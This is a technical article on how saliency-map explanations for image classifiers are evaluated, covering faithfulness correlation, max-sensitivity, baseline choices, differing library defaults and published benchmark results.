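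Probabilities also depend on the other classes. If a removed patch supported "husky" and "wolf" equally, both logits fall and the husky probability may not change. If the patch supported only "wolf", the husky probability rises while the husky logit stays the same. A map made from the husky logit contains no information about the wolf logit, so using probabilities in the test would lower the map's score because of effects it isn't meant to describe.

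Papers differ on whether to use logits or probabilities. Bhatt and colleagues used logits, and Satkiewicz and colleagues define their class score as a logit. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities for a set of deletion-type metrics, on the grounds that probabilities are bounded, easier to interpret and closer to the model's output. That is a good reason if the user cares about the final decision, but the map should then explain the probability too. A gradient method does this by differentiating after the softmax.

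### Predicted or true class

The choice between the predicted class and the true class matters only when the classifier is wrong, because otherwise they are the same. For a misclassified image, a map for the predicted class shows what led to the error, and a map for the true class shows the limited evidence for the correct class.

Faithfulness correlation can be misleading if the map explains the predicted class but the metric records the probability of a different, true class. With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so every drop for the predicted class is an equal rise for the true class. A map with a correlation of 0.8 for the predicted class would therefore score −0.8 for the true class. With more classes the reversal is less exact, but a true class that starts at a probability of 0.05 can fall by at most 0.05, which leaves little variation to correlate with the map's scores.

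This choice matters more when the classifier is wrong more often. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a case study of a breast MRI classifier, lists it among the choices that can change the results of such tests. The classifier was right on 57 per cent of its 116 test samples, so the two options would have given different target classes for about fifty of them.

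### Signed or absolute saliency

In the earlier example with weights of 3, 2, 1 and −2, taking absolute values of a perfect map lowered its correlation from 1 to 0.38. Making the drops absolute too lowers it further, to 0.23. Removing the pixels worth 3 and −2 together changes the score by only 1, because their effects mostly cancel, while their absolute saliency adds up to 5.

Setting negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, lowers the correlation far less. The map (3, 2, 1, 0) has a correlation of 0.96 with the same drops. It leaves out the evidence against the class but doesn't count it as evidence for the class.

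Satkiewicz and colleagues took absolute values of the maps but kept the sign of the score drops. This makes some sense for gradient maps with a grey baseline. Replacing a pixel with grey can brighten or darken it, depending on the photograph, so the gradient's sign alone does not predict whether the score will fall. In a map of contributions, the sign does predict this, so discarding it only loses information. A comparison that uses absolute values throughout may therefore disadvantage Integrated Gradients and favor the plain gradient, while a map with no negative values keeps the same score.

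### Images unlike any the classifier has seen

A more basic objection from critics of these tests is that a photograph with black squares or dots in it looks like nothing in the training data, so the classifier behaves unreliably on it. Its confidence may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels held no evidence, and the metric cannot separate this effect from the effect of losing evidence.

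Faithfulness correlation has some protection against this. If the strangeness costs the same amount of class score in every trial, it adds a constant to every drop, and Pearson correlation ignores constants. The damage comes from strangeness that varies between trials. Write $\sigma_e$ for the standard deviation of the drops due to lost evidence and $\sigma_s$ for that of the drops due to strangeness, and suppose the two are unrelated and the map has no relation to the strangeness. A map whose correlation with the lost evidence alone is $r_0$ will then score

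$$r = \frac{r_0}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_s^2/\sigma_e^2}}$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, a perfect map scores 0.71. In this simple case, every score shrinks by the same factor, so the methods keep their order. But some maps may well be correlated with strangeness. Blacking out a bright patch changes the image more jarringly than blacking out a dark one, and maps that multiply by the input tend to have larger values where the image is bright. Such maps could score higher just by tracking brightness.

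The simplest reply to the objection is to use a gentler baseline, such as a blurred copy of the image. Blurring avoids hard edges but keeps the broad colours, so a classifier that recognises a lemon by its yellow patch loses almost no useful information. Another option is to fill the gap with plausible content, either from a generative model or from the surrounding pixels. ROAD, which Poolpol and colleagues cite as a strategy for keeping altered images close to the training data, is one such method. However, if a model reconstructs half of a dog's face from the other half, the class score may not fall at all, even though the classifier was using the half that was removed.

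Another approach, which takes more computation, is to retrain the classifier on the altered images, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes the most salient features, retrains the model and checks how far its performance drops. Several attribution methods did little better on it than a random ranking. However, the retrained network is not the one the map explained. If the original relied on a dog's ears and the new one learns to use the tail, accuracy stays high and the map looks wrong even though it correctly marked the ears. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as when the hole is shaped like a dog. Retraining is better suited to studying which pixels carry information in a dataset than what one trained network does with one image.

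### A case study on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters in a medical setting. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their classifier was a vision transformer, which cuts images into patches and uses a calculation called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. They applied seven saliency methods to the 116 test samples and scored the maps by deletion. This metric removes patches in order of saliency, 5 per cent at a time, and measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area is better, because removing important patches should make confidence fall quickly.

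They compared four ways of removing a patch. Two replaced it with a fixed black or white value far outside the intensity range of the test scans, and a third used the scan's own lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the network, so it needs no replacement value. The table gives the areas for four of the saliency methods and for a random order of removal. It omits GMAR because the paper reports conflicting values for it under attention masking.

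| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method was within about 0.01 of random removal, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. All the areas were close to one third, roughly the average confidence expected from a three-class model with no useful information. A few extreme black patches probably spoiled the prediction wherever they were. With attention masking, random removal hurt the model much less, and Grad-CAM beat random removal by 0.176.

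In Poolpol and colleagues' figures, the choice of replacement for the removed patches had a large effect on whether the test separated good maps from random ones, but little effect on the order of the methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two of the four methods with all four replacements, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty. HiResCAM was always last. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on how one removes the patches. Poolpol and colleagues also write that methods did about as well as random removal with both fixed values, but with white patches the confidence intervals for the best two methods do not overlap with the one for random removal.

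The choice of class changed the order of the methods more. Some attention-based maps are not specific to any class, so the study averaged the other methods' maps over all three classes to make them comparable. Grad-CAM's area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which put it behind the plain attention map from the last layer, at 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's lead had come from using a map for a specific class. The averaged versions also used absolute gradients, so the loss of sign may account for some of the change.

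These results are for deletion on one moderately accurate model, and the black and white values were more extreme than those in an ordinary photograph. Elisha and colleagues tried black, blurred and noisy replacements with their own deletion-type metrics for image classifiers and found the same trends with each.

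## How max-sensitivity is computed

Max-sensitivity removes no pixels, so it needs no baseline or subset size of its own. It compares the saliency map of an image with the maps of slightly altered copies and records the largest difference. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the map of an image $x$, Yeh and colleagues define it for a radius $r$ as

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

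The maximum covers every input $y$ within the radius. In the paper's experiments, the distance between inputs is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any one pixel. A radius of 0.1 therefore lets all the pixels change at once, each by up to 0.1. The distance between maps is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences.

Bhatt and colleagues use the same two distances, but their maximum covers only real data points with the same model output:

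$$\mu_M = \max_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} \|\phi(z) - \phi(x)\|, \qquad \mathcal{N}_r = \{z \in \mathcal{D} : \|z - x\| \le r,\ f(z) = f(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $f$ is the model's output. A related metric, average sensitivity, replaces the maximum with a mean over the same neighbours.

The two definitions can give similar results for a table with a few columns, because many records lie close together, but two photographs almost always differ by more than 0.1 at some pixel. Even between consecutive video frames, a slight camera movement turns bright pixels dark along sharp edges. The second definition then has no neighbours to compare, so it gives either zero for every saliency method or no score at all. A radius large enough to include another photograph would usually bring in a different scene, whose saliency map ought to differ. The first definition always has inputs to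 test, but they are mostly noisy copies unlike anything in the dataset.

The effect of the condition on the output depends on what $f$ is. If $f$ is the predicted label, the condition excludes neighbours that the classifier puts in another class. If $f$ is the class score, it excludes almost every neighbour, because two inputs almost never have exactly the same score. Yeh and colleagues don't impose this condition, so their maximum can include neighbours that the classifier labels differently.

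### A map that flips while the class score stays the same

Suppose a classifier has two input pixels and the class score $\max(a, b)$, the image has $a = 1.00$ and $b = 0.95$, and the radius is 0.1. Only the larger pixel affects the score, so the gradient map is (1, 0). Lowering $a$ by 0.04 and raising $b$ by 0.05 stays within the radius and gives $a = 0.96$ and $b = 1.00$. The class score is still 1.00, but $b$ is now the larger pixel, so the gradient map is (0, 1). The distance between the two maps is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. These are the only two possible gradient maps, except at ties, where the gradient is undefined, so the max-sensitivity is 1.41.

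Both maps are correct. At the first point, a tiny increase in $a$ raises the score but a tiny increase in $b$ does not. At the second point, the reverse is true. The high max-sensitivity comes from the shape of the function, not from an error in the saliency method.

Other methods react differently to the same change. With a black baseline, the Shapley values are (0.525, 0.475) before the change and (0.48, 0.52) after it. Both pixels get large values because either one alone can produce a high score. If we scale every map to unit length, the Shapley map moves by at most 0.19 within the radius. The one-pixel occlusion map goes from (0.05, 0) to (0, 0.04), a distance of only 0.06. After scaling, these two maps become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distance between them grows to 1.41.

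### Why the score stays finite

The local Lipschitz constant is a closely related measure. It is the largest ratio between the change in the map and the change in the input:

$$L(x, r) = \sup_{0 < \|\delta\| \le r} \frac{\|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Since no input moves further than $r$, max-sensitivity is at most $r \times L(x, r)$. In the example, the gradient flips once the two pixels' values cross, and the smallest change that makes them equal moves each by 0.025. $L(x, r)$ is therefore about $1.41 / 0.025 = 57$, which gives a bound of about 5.7. This bound is loose, as the actual max-sensitivity is 1.41.

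If the image starts at (1.00, 0.999), each pixel needs to move only 0.0005, and the ratio rises to about 2,800. The ratio grows without limit as the two pixels approach equality, while max-sensitivity remains 1.41. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps like this wherever a unit switches on or off, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant may be infinite. Max-sensitivity doesn't divide by the size of the input change, so it can't exceed $2M$ if no map has a norm greater than $M$.

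### The procedure

No one can check every image within the radius, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the maximum from 50 random points. For one image, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Make the saliency map of the original image and divide it by its Euclidean length, so that its length becomes 1.
2. Draw a random image within the radius, for example by adding a separate random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel.
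3. Make a map of the new image for the same class and scale it to length 1.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the two scaled maps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 distances, and keep the largest.

Yeh and colleagues averaged the result over 50 images. They scaled the maps so that a method could not get a better score just by returning smaller numbers.

The procedure needs 51 saliency maps per image, whereas faithfulness correlation needs only one, so slow saliency methods take a long time to test. Yeh and colleagues used 200 noisy copies for each SmoothGrad map, so measuring SmoothGrad's max-sensitivity at their settings takes 10,200 gradient calculations per image.

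A method that relies on random sampling, such as SHAP or LIME, can give two different maps for the same image, and max-sensitivity counts this difference as a reaction to the noise in the input. Running the metric with a radius of zero shows how much of the score comes from the method's own randomness.

### Reading the score as a similarity

With unit-length maps, max-sensitivity has a simple interpretation. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two scaled maps and $d$ the distance between them. Expanding the square gives

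$$d^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the maps. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps at right angles, is therefore $\cos\theta = 1 - d^2/2$.

| Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.16 | 0.33 |
| 1.41 | 0.00 |
| 2.00 | −1.00 |

Yeh and colleagues report an average max-sensitivity of 1.16 for gradient-times-input maps of ImageNet photographs. For a single image, this value would mean that the least similar map among the 50 noisy copies had a similarity of 0.33 to the original map. For an average over images, the mean of these lowest similarities is at most 0.33, because squaring the distances gives extra weight to the large ones.

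When maps are scaled to unit length, no score can exceed 2, and a score of 2 would require the map to reverse all its signs. A higher score must therefore come from some other scaling. An MNIST table in the same paper's appendix lists 2.32 for the gradient, 2.05 for Integrated Gradients and 2.36 for Guided Backpropagation, about four times the values for the same methods in the main text. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the appendix figures are best left out of comparisons.

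Maps with no negative values have a lower maximum distance, 1.41, because their similarity cannot fall below zero. Even unrelated maps of this kind look fairly similar, because no pixel has opposite signs in the two maps. If the pixels of both maps are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the maps have a similarity of about 0.75 and a distance of about 0.71. Two unrelated noise maps with mixed signs would be about 1.41 apart. Taking absolute values can therefore make a method seem much more stable, even if its map is pure noise.

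### Random noise and deliberate search

The largest of 50 sampled distances can never exceed the true maximum, but it can fall far below it. Suppose the image in the two-pixel example is (1.00, 0.82) instead. The gradient still flips within the radius, so the true max-sensitivity is still 1.41. However, the noise can close a gap of at most 0.20 between the pixels, and only 0.5 per cent of uniform draws close the gap of 0.18 needed for a flip. The chance of sampling a flip is about 5 per cent with 10 samples, 22 per cent with 50 and 63 per cent with 200. If no sample flips the gradient, the test reports a perfect score of 0.

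Random sampling misses far more of the possible changes in a full-sized image. Suppose a map changes when a weighted sum of all $d$ pixels crosses some threshold, and all the weights have the same size $w$. If the noise in each pixel is uniform between $-r$ and $r$, the changes to different pixels mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by $wr\sqrt{d/3}$. Changing every pixel by $r$ in the direction that matches the sign of its weight moves the sum by $wrd$. This is $\sqrt{3d}$ times as far, or 388 times for a 224-by-224 image. The largest of 50 random moves is typically only 2.2 times the usual size, which is less than 1 per cent of the largest possible move.

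One can search for those worst cases deliberately. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019), which Yeh and colleagues cite, showed that an imperceptible change to an image can greatly change its saliency map. According to Sarpong and Commey, later work has documented that attackers can produce arbitrary maps with almost no effect on the prediction. One way to search is to adjust the image in small steps that each increase the distance between the maps, while keeping the predicted class the same. On a ReLU network, the gradient map is constant between its jumps, so it gives the search no direction to follow. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^v)$, solves this.

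A search also gives only a lower bound, since it may miss the worst image, but the bound is usually much tighter. For smooth networks, Yeh and colleagues derive an upper bound for the unscaled gradient map. If the size of the matrix of second derivatives is at most $H$ within the radius $r$, the gradient changes by at most $Hr$, so a model with low curvature has steady gradient maps.

Sampled noise is a reasonable stand-in for grain or other accidental disturbances, where typical behaviour matters. But a low max-sensitivity score from sampled noise offers little reassurance if someone might alter an image on purpose to hide what a classifier relies on.

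### Why scores from different libraries don't match

Captum's *Metrics* and the Quantus documentation both describe their max-sensitivity metric as the one from Yeh and colleagues, but neither library uses the 2019 settings by default.

| Setting | Yeh and colleagues | Captum | Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 50 | 10 | 200 |
| Noise | within an L-infinity radius | uniform | Gaussian |
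| Noise setting | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Scaling | each map to length 1 | difference divided by length of original map | difference divided by a norm |

With Captum's default radius, the gradient map in the first two-pixel example would have a perfect score. The gap is 0.05 and the noise can narrow it by at most 0.04, so the map never flips.

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so unless the software clips it, some pixel values can change by more than any fixed radius allows. The *Getting Started* example in Quantus instead uses uniform noise and 10 samples, with the same setting of 0.2, so users who follow different pages of the Quantus documentation will run different tests.

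Scaling also causes differences. The Captum source code divides the change in the map by the length of the original map and does not rescale the new map. The next table shows the effect for an original map of (3, 4), which has length 5. It also shows division by the map's largest value, an optional first step in Quantus.

| New map | Both maps scaled to length 1 | Change divided by original length | Both maps divided by largest value | No scaling |
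|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| (4, 3) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| (8, −6) | 1.41 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 11.18 |

In the first row, the map doubles without changing its pattern. Yeh and colleagues' scaling removes this change, while Captum's gives it a score of 1.00. Captum's version makes sense if the size of the values matters to the user, but its scores can exceed 2 and the cosine formula doesn't apply.

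Quantus' documentation is ambiguous about scaling. The function signature turns normalisation off by default, but the parameter's description lists the default as on. The documentation also specifies a Frobenius norm (here the same as Euclidean length) for the denominator, but not what it is the norm of. If it is the norm of the original map, the calculation matches Captum's. If it is the norm of the image, a brighter photograph gets a lower score for the same change in its map.

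Smaller libraries add variants. attribench normalises both maps before taking the difference. beexai divides the change in the map by the length of the noise and multiplies the result by 100, which makes its "sensitivity" closer to a Lipschitz constant. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.1 has a length of about 1.6 on an MNIST digit and 12.9 on a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels. A change of 1.00 in the map would therefore score about 62 on the digit and 8 on the larger image.

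A published max-sensitivity of 0.4 can't be interpreted without knowing the radius, the type of noise, the number of samples and the scaling. Comparisons between saliency methods are more reliable when they use the same code and settings for every method.

### A perfect score for an empty map

Like a uniform map, a map with the same bright spot in the centre for every photograph would score exactly 0, although it contains no information about the classifier or the image. Methods that use the image but ignore the classifier, such as edge detectors, can also score well because the network doesn't affect their maps.

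Low scores are therefore easy to obtain, and smoothing an existing method's maps can lower its score, so Yeh and colleagues used infidelity to check whether maps still described the model after becoming less sensitive.

### When the model itself changes

A map may also change because the classifier has started to respond to something else. Yeh and colleagues raise this as an objection to minimising sensitivity at all. They add that a map built from the model's rates of change is likely to be more sensitive than the model's output. In the two-pixel example, the output stayed the same, but a different pixel came to control it.

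Bhatt and colleagues require the same predicted class, which removes only the most obvious cases. Quantus has an option that returns no score for an image if the noise changes the prediction. This is reasonable when comparing saliency methods on one classifier, but it could mislead when comparing two classifiers, because the less stable one would have more of its difficult images excluded and so might get a better average.

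It helps to record how much the class score changes along with the map. If both change a lot, the result is weak evidence about the saliency method. If only the map changes, the method may be unstable, but as the example shows, the model's dependence on its pixels may also have changed without affecting the score.

### What counts as a small change

The radius is in the units of the classifier's input, so the same number can mean different amounts of visible noise. The table converts three radii into brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column is for inputs normalised as in Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb*, which subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The conversion uses the red channel's standard deviation, 0.229.

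| Radius | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 1 | Standardised pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 51.0 | 25.5 | 11.7 |

A change of one level is invisible, but random changes of up to 51 levels cover the photograph in obvious grain, which makes it much harder to argue that the map should stay the same.

Enlarging the radius can never lower the true maximum for a given image, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one, but it can lower a sampled estimate. In a large image, uniform noise produces copies that all lie at nearly the same Euclidean distance from the original. For 224 by 224 pixels, that distance varies by only about 0.2 per cent. A test with a radius of 0.1 therefore gives almost no information about sensitivity at 0.01, so reporting scores for several radii is more informative than reporting one.

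### Early results on tabular data

Bhatt and colleagues measured max-sensitivity on three tabular datasets: Adult (census records), Iris and MIMIC. They also measured faithfulness on the last two. For each test point in a set, they found the training points within the radius and compared the maps. The table gives the average over ten runs.

| Method | Adult, radius 2 | Iris, radius 0.2 | MIMIC, radius 4 |
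|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.060 | 0.310 | 0.006 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.191 | 0.477 | 0.083 |
| Gradient | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 0.298 | 0.077 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.019 | 0.495 | 0.019 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.074 | 0.850 | 0.135 |

A different method has the lowest max-sensitivity on each dataset. Integrated Gradients ranks lowest on Adult but second highest on Iris. On MIMIC, the scores of SHAP and Shapley sampling differ by a factor of about 14, and their faithfulness scores also differ considerably, so how a method approximates its target may matter as much as the target itself.

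At a fixed point, max-sensitivity cannot fall as the radius grows. Bhatt and colleagues remark that sensitivity does fall, but their table changes the dataset along with the radius. A later table reports a max-sensitivity of 0.68 for SHAP on Adult at radius 1, more than ten times its score at radius 2. They scaled maps to unit length before the aggregation experiments, which produced the later table, so different scaling may be the reason.

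## How common saliency methods score under the two metrics

Yeh and colleagues introduced max-sensitivity in a 2019 paper that also gave the first scores for images. They used random images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (colour pictures 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), and reported max-sensitivity alongside infidelity, not faithfulness correlation.

The table gives their results for contribution maps without smoothing. To turn the gradient and Guided Backpropagation into contributions, they multiplied each map by the difference between the image and the baseline. Lower scores are better in every column.

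| Method | MNIST, max-sens. | MNIST, infidelity | CIFAR-10, max-sens. | CIFAR-10, infidelity | ImageNet, max-sens. | ImageNet, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Guided Backpropagation times input | 0.58 | 2.38 | 1.18 | 15.99 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 5.78 | – | – |
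| Square | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Square, Yeh and colleagues' own method, finds the map with the lowest possible infidelity when a random square is removed from the image. The infidelity columns use that same change, so Square's lead there is expected. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the random subsets that define Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity instead.

On ImageNet, Square has the best infidelity and the worst max-sensitivity. Its predictions of the drop in class score are typically off by about 0.2 (the square root of its infidelity, 0.04), compared with 0.5 for gradient times input. But its max-sensitivity is 1.33, which for a single image would mean that the map for at least one noisy copy had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the original map.

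The two metrics don't always disagree like this. On MNIST, Square is the best method on both, and on CIFAR-10 only SHAP has a lower max-sensitivity than Square. Sampling may be part of the reason. A square 16 pixels wide fits into a 224-by-224 photograph in more than 40,000 positions, but into an MNIST image in only 169. A map fitted to a random sample of squares could therefore vary much more from run to run on a photograph.

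Infidelity values can't be compared across datasets. Gradient times input has an infidelity 64 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, but infidelity squares the errors, so equally good maps would produce that ratio if the CIFAR-10 classifier's scores varied eight times as much.

For MNIST, Yeh and colleagues also measured the maps without multiplying them by the image. Max-sensitivity rose from 0.56 to 0.86 for the gradient and from 0.47 to 0.77 for Integrated Gradients. Most of a digit image is black, so the multiplication removes nearly all of the background from the map. The lower scores with multiplication suggest that the gradient is steadier on the strokes than on the background.

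### Seventeen methods on one benchmark

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, scored 17 saliency methods with 20 metrics, including faithfulness correlation and max-sensitivity. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers images, 3D scans and point clouds. For images, they tested three networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 and DeiT, a vision transformer) on ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and aerial views. They scored 50 images for each combination of dataset, network, method and metric.

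LATEC compares ranks because raw scores from different metrics are on different scales and are often very skewed. For each metric, Klein and colleagues standardised the scores, took the median for each pair of dataset and network, averaged the medians and ranked the methods. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between methods, so first and second place may be almost tied.

Several methods are variants of ones described earlier. Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, replaces the single baseline of Integrated Gradients with a random sample of baselines, and DeepLIFT SHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ weight the grids differently than Grad-CAM does. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to random combinations of regions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each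 unit's share among its inputs according to what they contributed. The three attention methods build maps from a transformer's attention weights, so their ranks come from DeiT alone.

The table lists the image ranks in order of max-sensitivity, with 1 as the best.

| Method | Level of detail | Faithfulness correlation | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | pixels | top 6 | 1 |
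| DeepLIFT | pixels | 7 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | pixels | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | pixels | 3 | 4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | pixels | 9 | 5 |
| LRP | pixels | 12 | 6 |
| Expected Gradients | pixels | top 6 | 7 |
| Gradient | pixels | 11 | 8 |
| Raw attention | regions | 15 | 9 |
| LRP attention | regions | 16 | 10 |
| Attention rollout | regions | 17 | 11 |
| Grad-CAM | regions | top 6 | 12 |
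| Score-CAM | regions | 8 | 13 |
| Occlusion | regions | 2 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | regions | 10 | 15 |
| LIME | regions | 14 | 16 |
| Kernel SHAP | regions | 13 | 17 |

Occlusion has the widest gap between its ranks, placing second on faithfulness correlation and 14th on max-sensitivity. On point clouds, it ranks first of 14 methods on faithfulness correlation and 13th on max-sensitivity. Grad-CAM also ranks at least six places worse on max-sensitivity than on faithfulness correlation, while LRP and the three attention methods each rank six places better.

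Gradient times input and DeepLIFT SHAP rank in the top five on both metrics, and LIME and Kernel SHAP rank near the bottom on both. But across all 17 methods, the rank correlation between the two metrics is below 0.45. With so few methods, a correlation of that size could occur by chance even if the two rankings were unrelated.

Klein and colleagues found that methods usually ranked similarly across datasets and networks. The main exceptions were the Grad-CAM family, whose ranks depended more on the network, and LRP, which behaved differently on transformers. For these methods, a single overall rank may not reflect how well they perform on any of the three networks.

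### Later scores on ImageNet

Satkiewicz and colleagues give scores for both metrics on the same classifiers, which show how far apart the methods are, as ranks cannot. Besides ResNet-50, they tested VGG11, an older convolutional network, and PVT, a transformer that works with smaller image patches than most transformers do. The faithfulness correlations come from their patch-based test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

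Max-sensitivity was measured with barely visible noise, set to 0.02 on images scaled from −1 to 1. The scores are normalised as in Captum, so they can exceed 2. Each cell of the table gives faithfulness correlation first (higher is better) and max-sensitivity second (lower is better).

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG11 | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.24 / 0.95 | 0.46 / 0.90 | 0.11 / 1.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 / 0.79 | 0.43 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 1.37 |
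| GradientSHAP | 0.23 / 1.40 | 0.43 / 1.09 | 0.07 / 2.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 / 0.98 | 0.36 / 0.93 | 0.09 / 1.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.57 |
| SoftPullback | 0.39 / 0.12 | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 1.07 |

SoftPullback is their own method, a modified gradient.

Faithfulness correlation depends more on the network than on which of the five established methods is used. The gradient method scores 0.11 on PVT and 0.46 on VGG11, while the five methods are within 0.16 of each other on any one network. A score of 0.3 would be the highest in the table for PVT but the lowest for VGG11.

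Scores also vary a lot from image to image. On ResNet-50, the gradient's faithfulness correlation has a standard deviation of 0.36. If the errors are independent, the difference between two averages over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.016. The gradient and Integrated Gradients are therefore indistinguishable on ResNet-50, and their gap on VGG11 could also be noise.

The gradient's max-sensitivity is close to 1 on all three networks. This means that under barely visible noise, the largest sampled change in the gradient map has, on average, about the same norm as the map itself.

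*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured max-sensitivity on another transformer, ViT-B/16, using 200 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. It scored faithfulness with pixel flipping and selectivity instead of faithfulness correlation, so only its max-sensitivity figures belong in this comparison. In the table, αβ-LRP is a version of LRP that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

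| Method | Max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.29 |
| LRP attention | 1.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| LRP-γ | 0.30 |
| Attention rollout | 0.21 |
| αβ-LRP | 0.17 |

The gradient's 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.23 to 1.35 and Kernel SHAP's is 0.87 to 0.93, so the choice of sample images does not explain the gap between them. SmoothGrad is more stable than the gradient here, as it is on all three of Satkiewicz and colleagues' networks, but Klein and colleagues found that smoothing did not substantially improve robustness.

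### Why gradient maps jump

The gradient map for $\max(a, b)$ flipped when the other pixel became the larger one. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, cause the same kind of jump in a real network, and so do ReLU units when they switch on or off.

A version of an example from Satkiewicz and colleagues shows how much a single unit can matter. Take an image with four pixels and the class score

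$$S = \text{ReLU}(a+b+c+d) - \text{ReLU}(a+b+c)$$

Let $a = 0.01$, $b = c = 0$ and $d = 2$. Both units are on and their gradients with respect to $a$, $b$ and $c$ cancel, so the overall gradient is (0, 0, 0, 1). If $a$ falls to −0.01, the second unit switches off and the gradient becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). The class score only falls from 2.00 to 1.99, but the distance between the two maps, each scaled to length 1, is 1.00.

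Multiplying by the input hides the jump here, partly by luck, because the three pixels that gained a gradient have values at or near zero. With $b = 1$ and $c = -1$, the sums and the class score are the same as before, but gradient times input goes from (0, 0, 0, 2) to (−0.01, 1, −1, 2), and the distance after scaling is 0.61. A deep network like ResNet-50 computes millions of ReLU outputs for each photograph, and many of them will be close enough to zero for slight noise to switch them.

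SoftPullback provides a good test of this explanation because it changes only the backward calculation, so the classifier's output stays the same. The ordinary gradient multiplies by 1 if a unit's input $z$ is positive and by 0 otherwise. SoftPullback instead multiplies by $\Phi(z/0.6)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If $z$ falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the ordinary factor drops from 1 to 0, while the soft factor drops only from 0.57 to 0.43. SoftPullback softens max-pooling in a similar way.

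Softening is the only difference between SoftPullback and the gradient on the two convolutional networks, and it cuts max-sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.12 on ResNet-50 and from 0.90 to 0.21 on VGG11. Satkiewicz and colleagues applied no softening on PVT because its units are smoother. SoftPullback differs from the gradient in other ways there, and its max-sensitivity is no better. They also varied the amount of softening on the convolutional networks. The maps generally became steadier as softening increased, but raising it above the amount used for these scores also lowered faithfulness correlation.

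So hard switches explain most of the gradient's instability in ReLU networks. Something else must contribute in transformers, because the gradient's max-sensitivity is just as high on PVT, which has no hard switches.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over many points, so a jump at one point changes only one term of the average. Its maps are steadier than those of gradient times input on all three of Yeh and colleagues' datasets, and steadier than those of both gradient methods on LATEC. They are also steadier than the plain gradient's maps on ResNet-50 and VGG11, but less steady on PVT, where Integrated Gradients scores 1.37 and the gradient 1.03.

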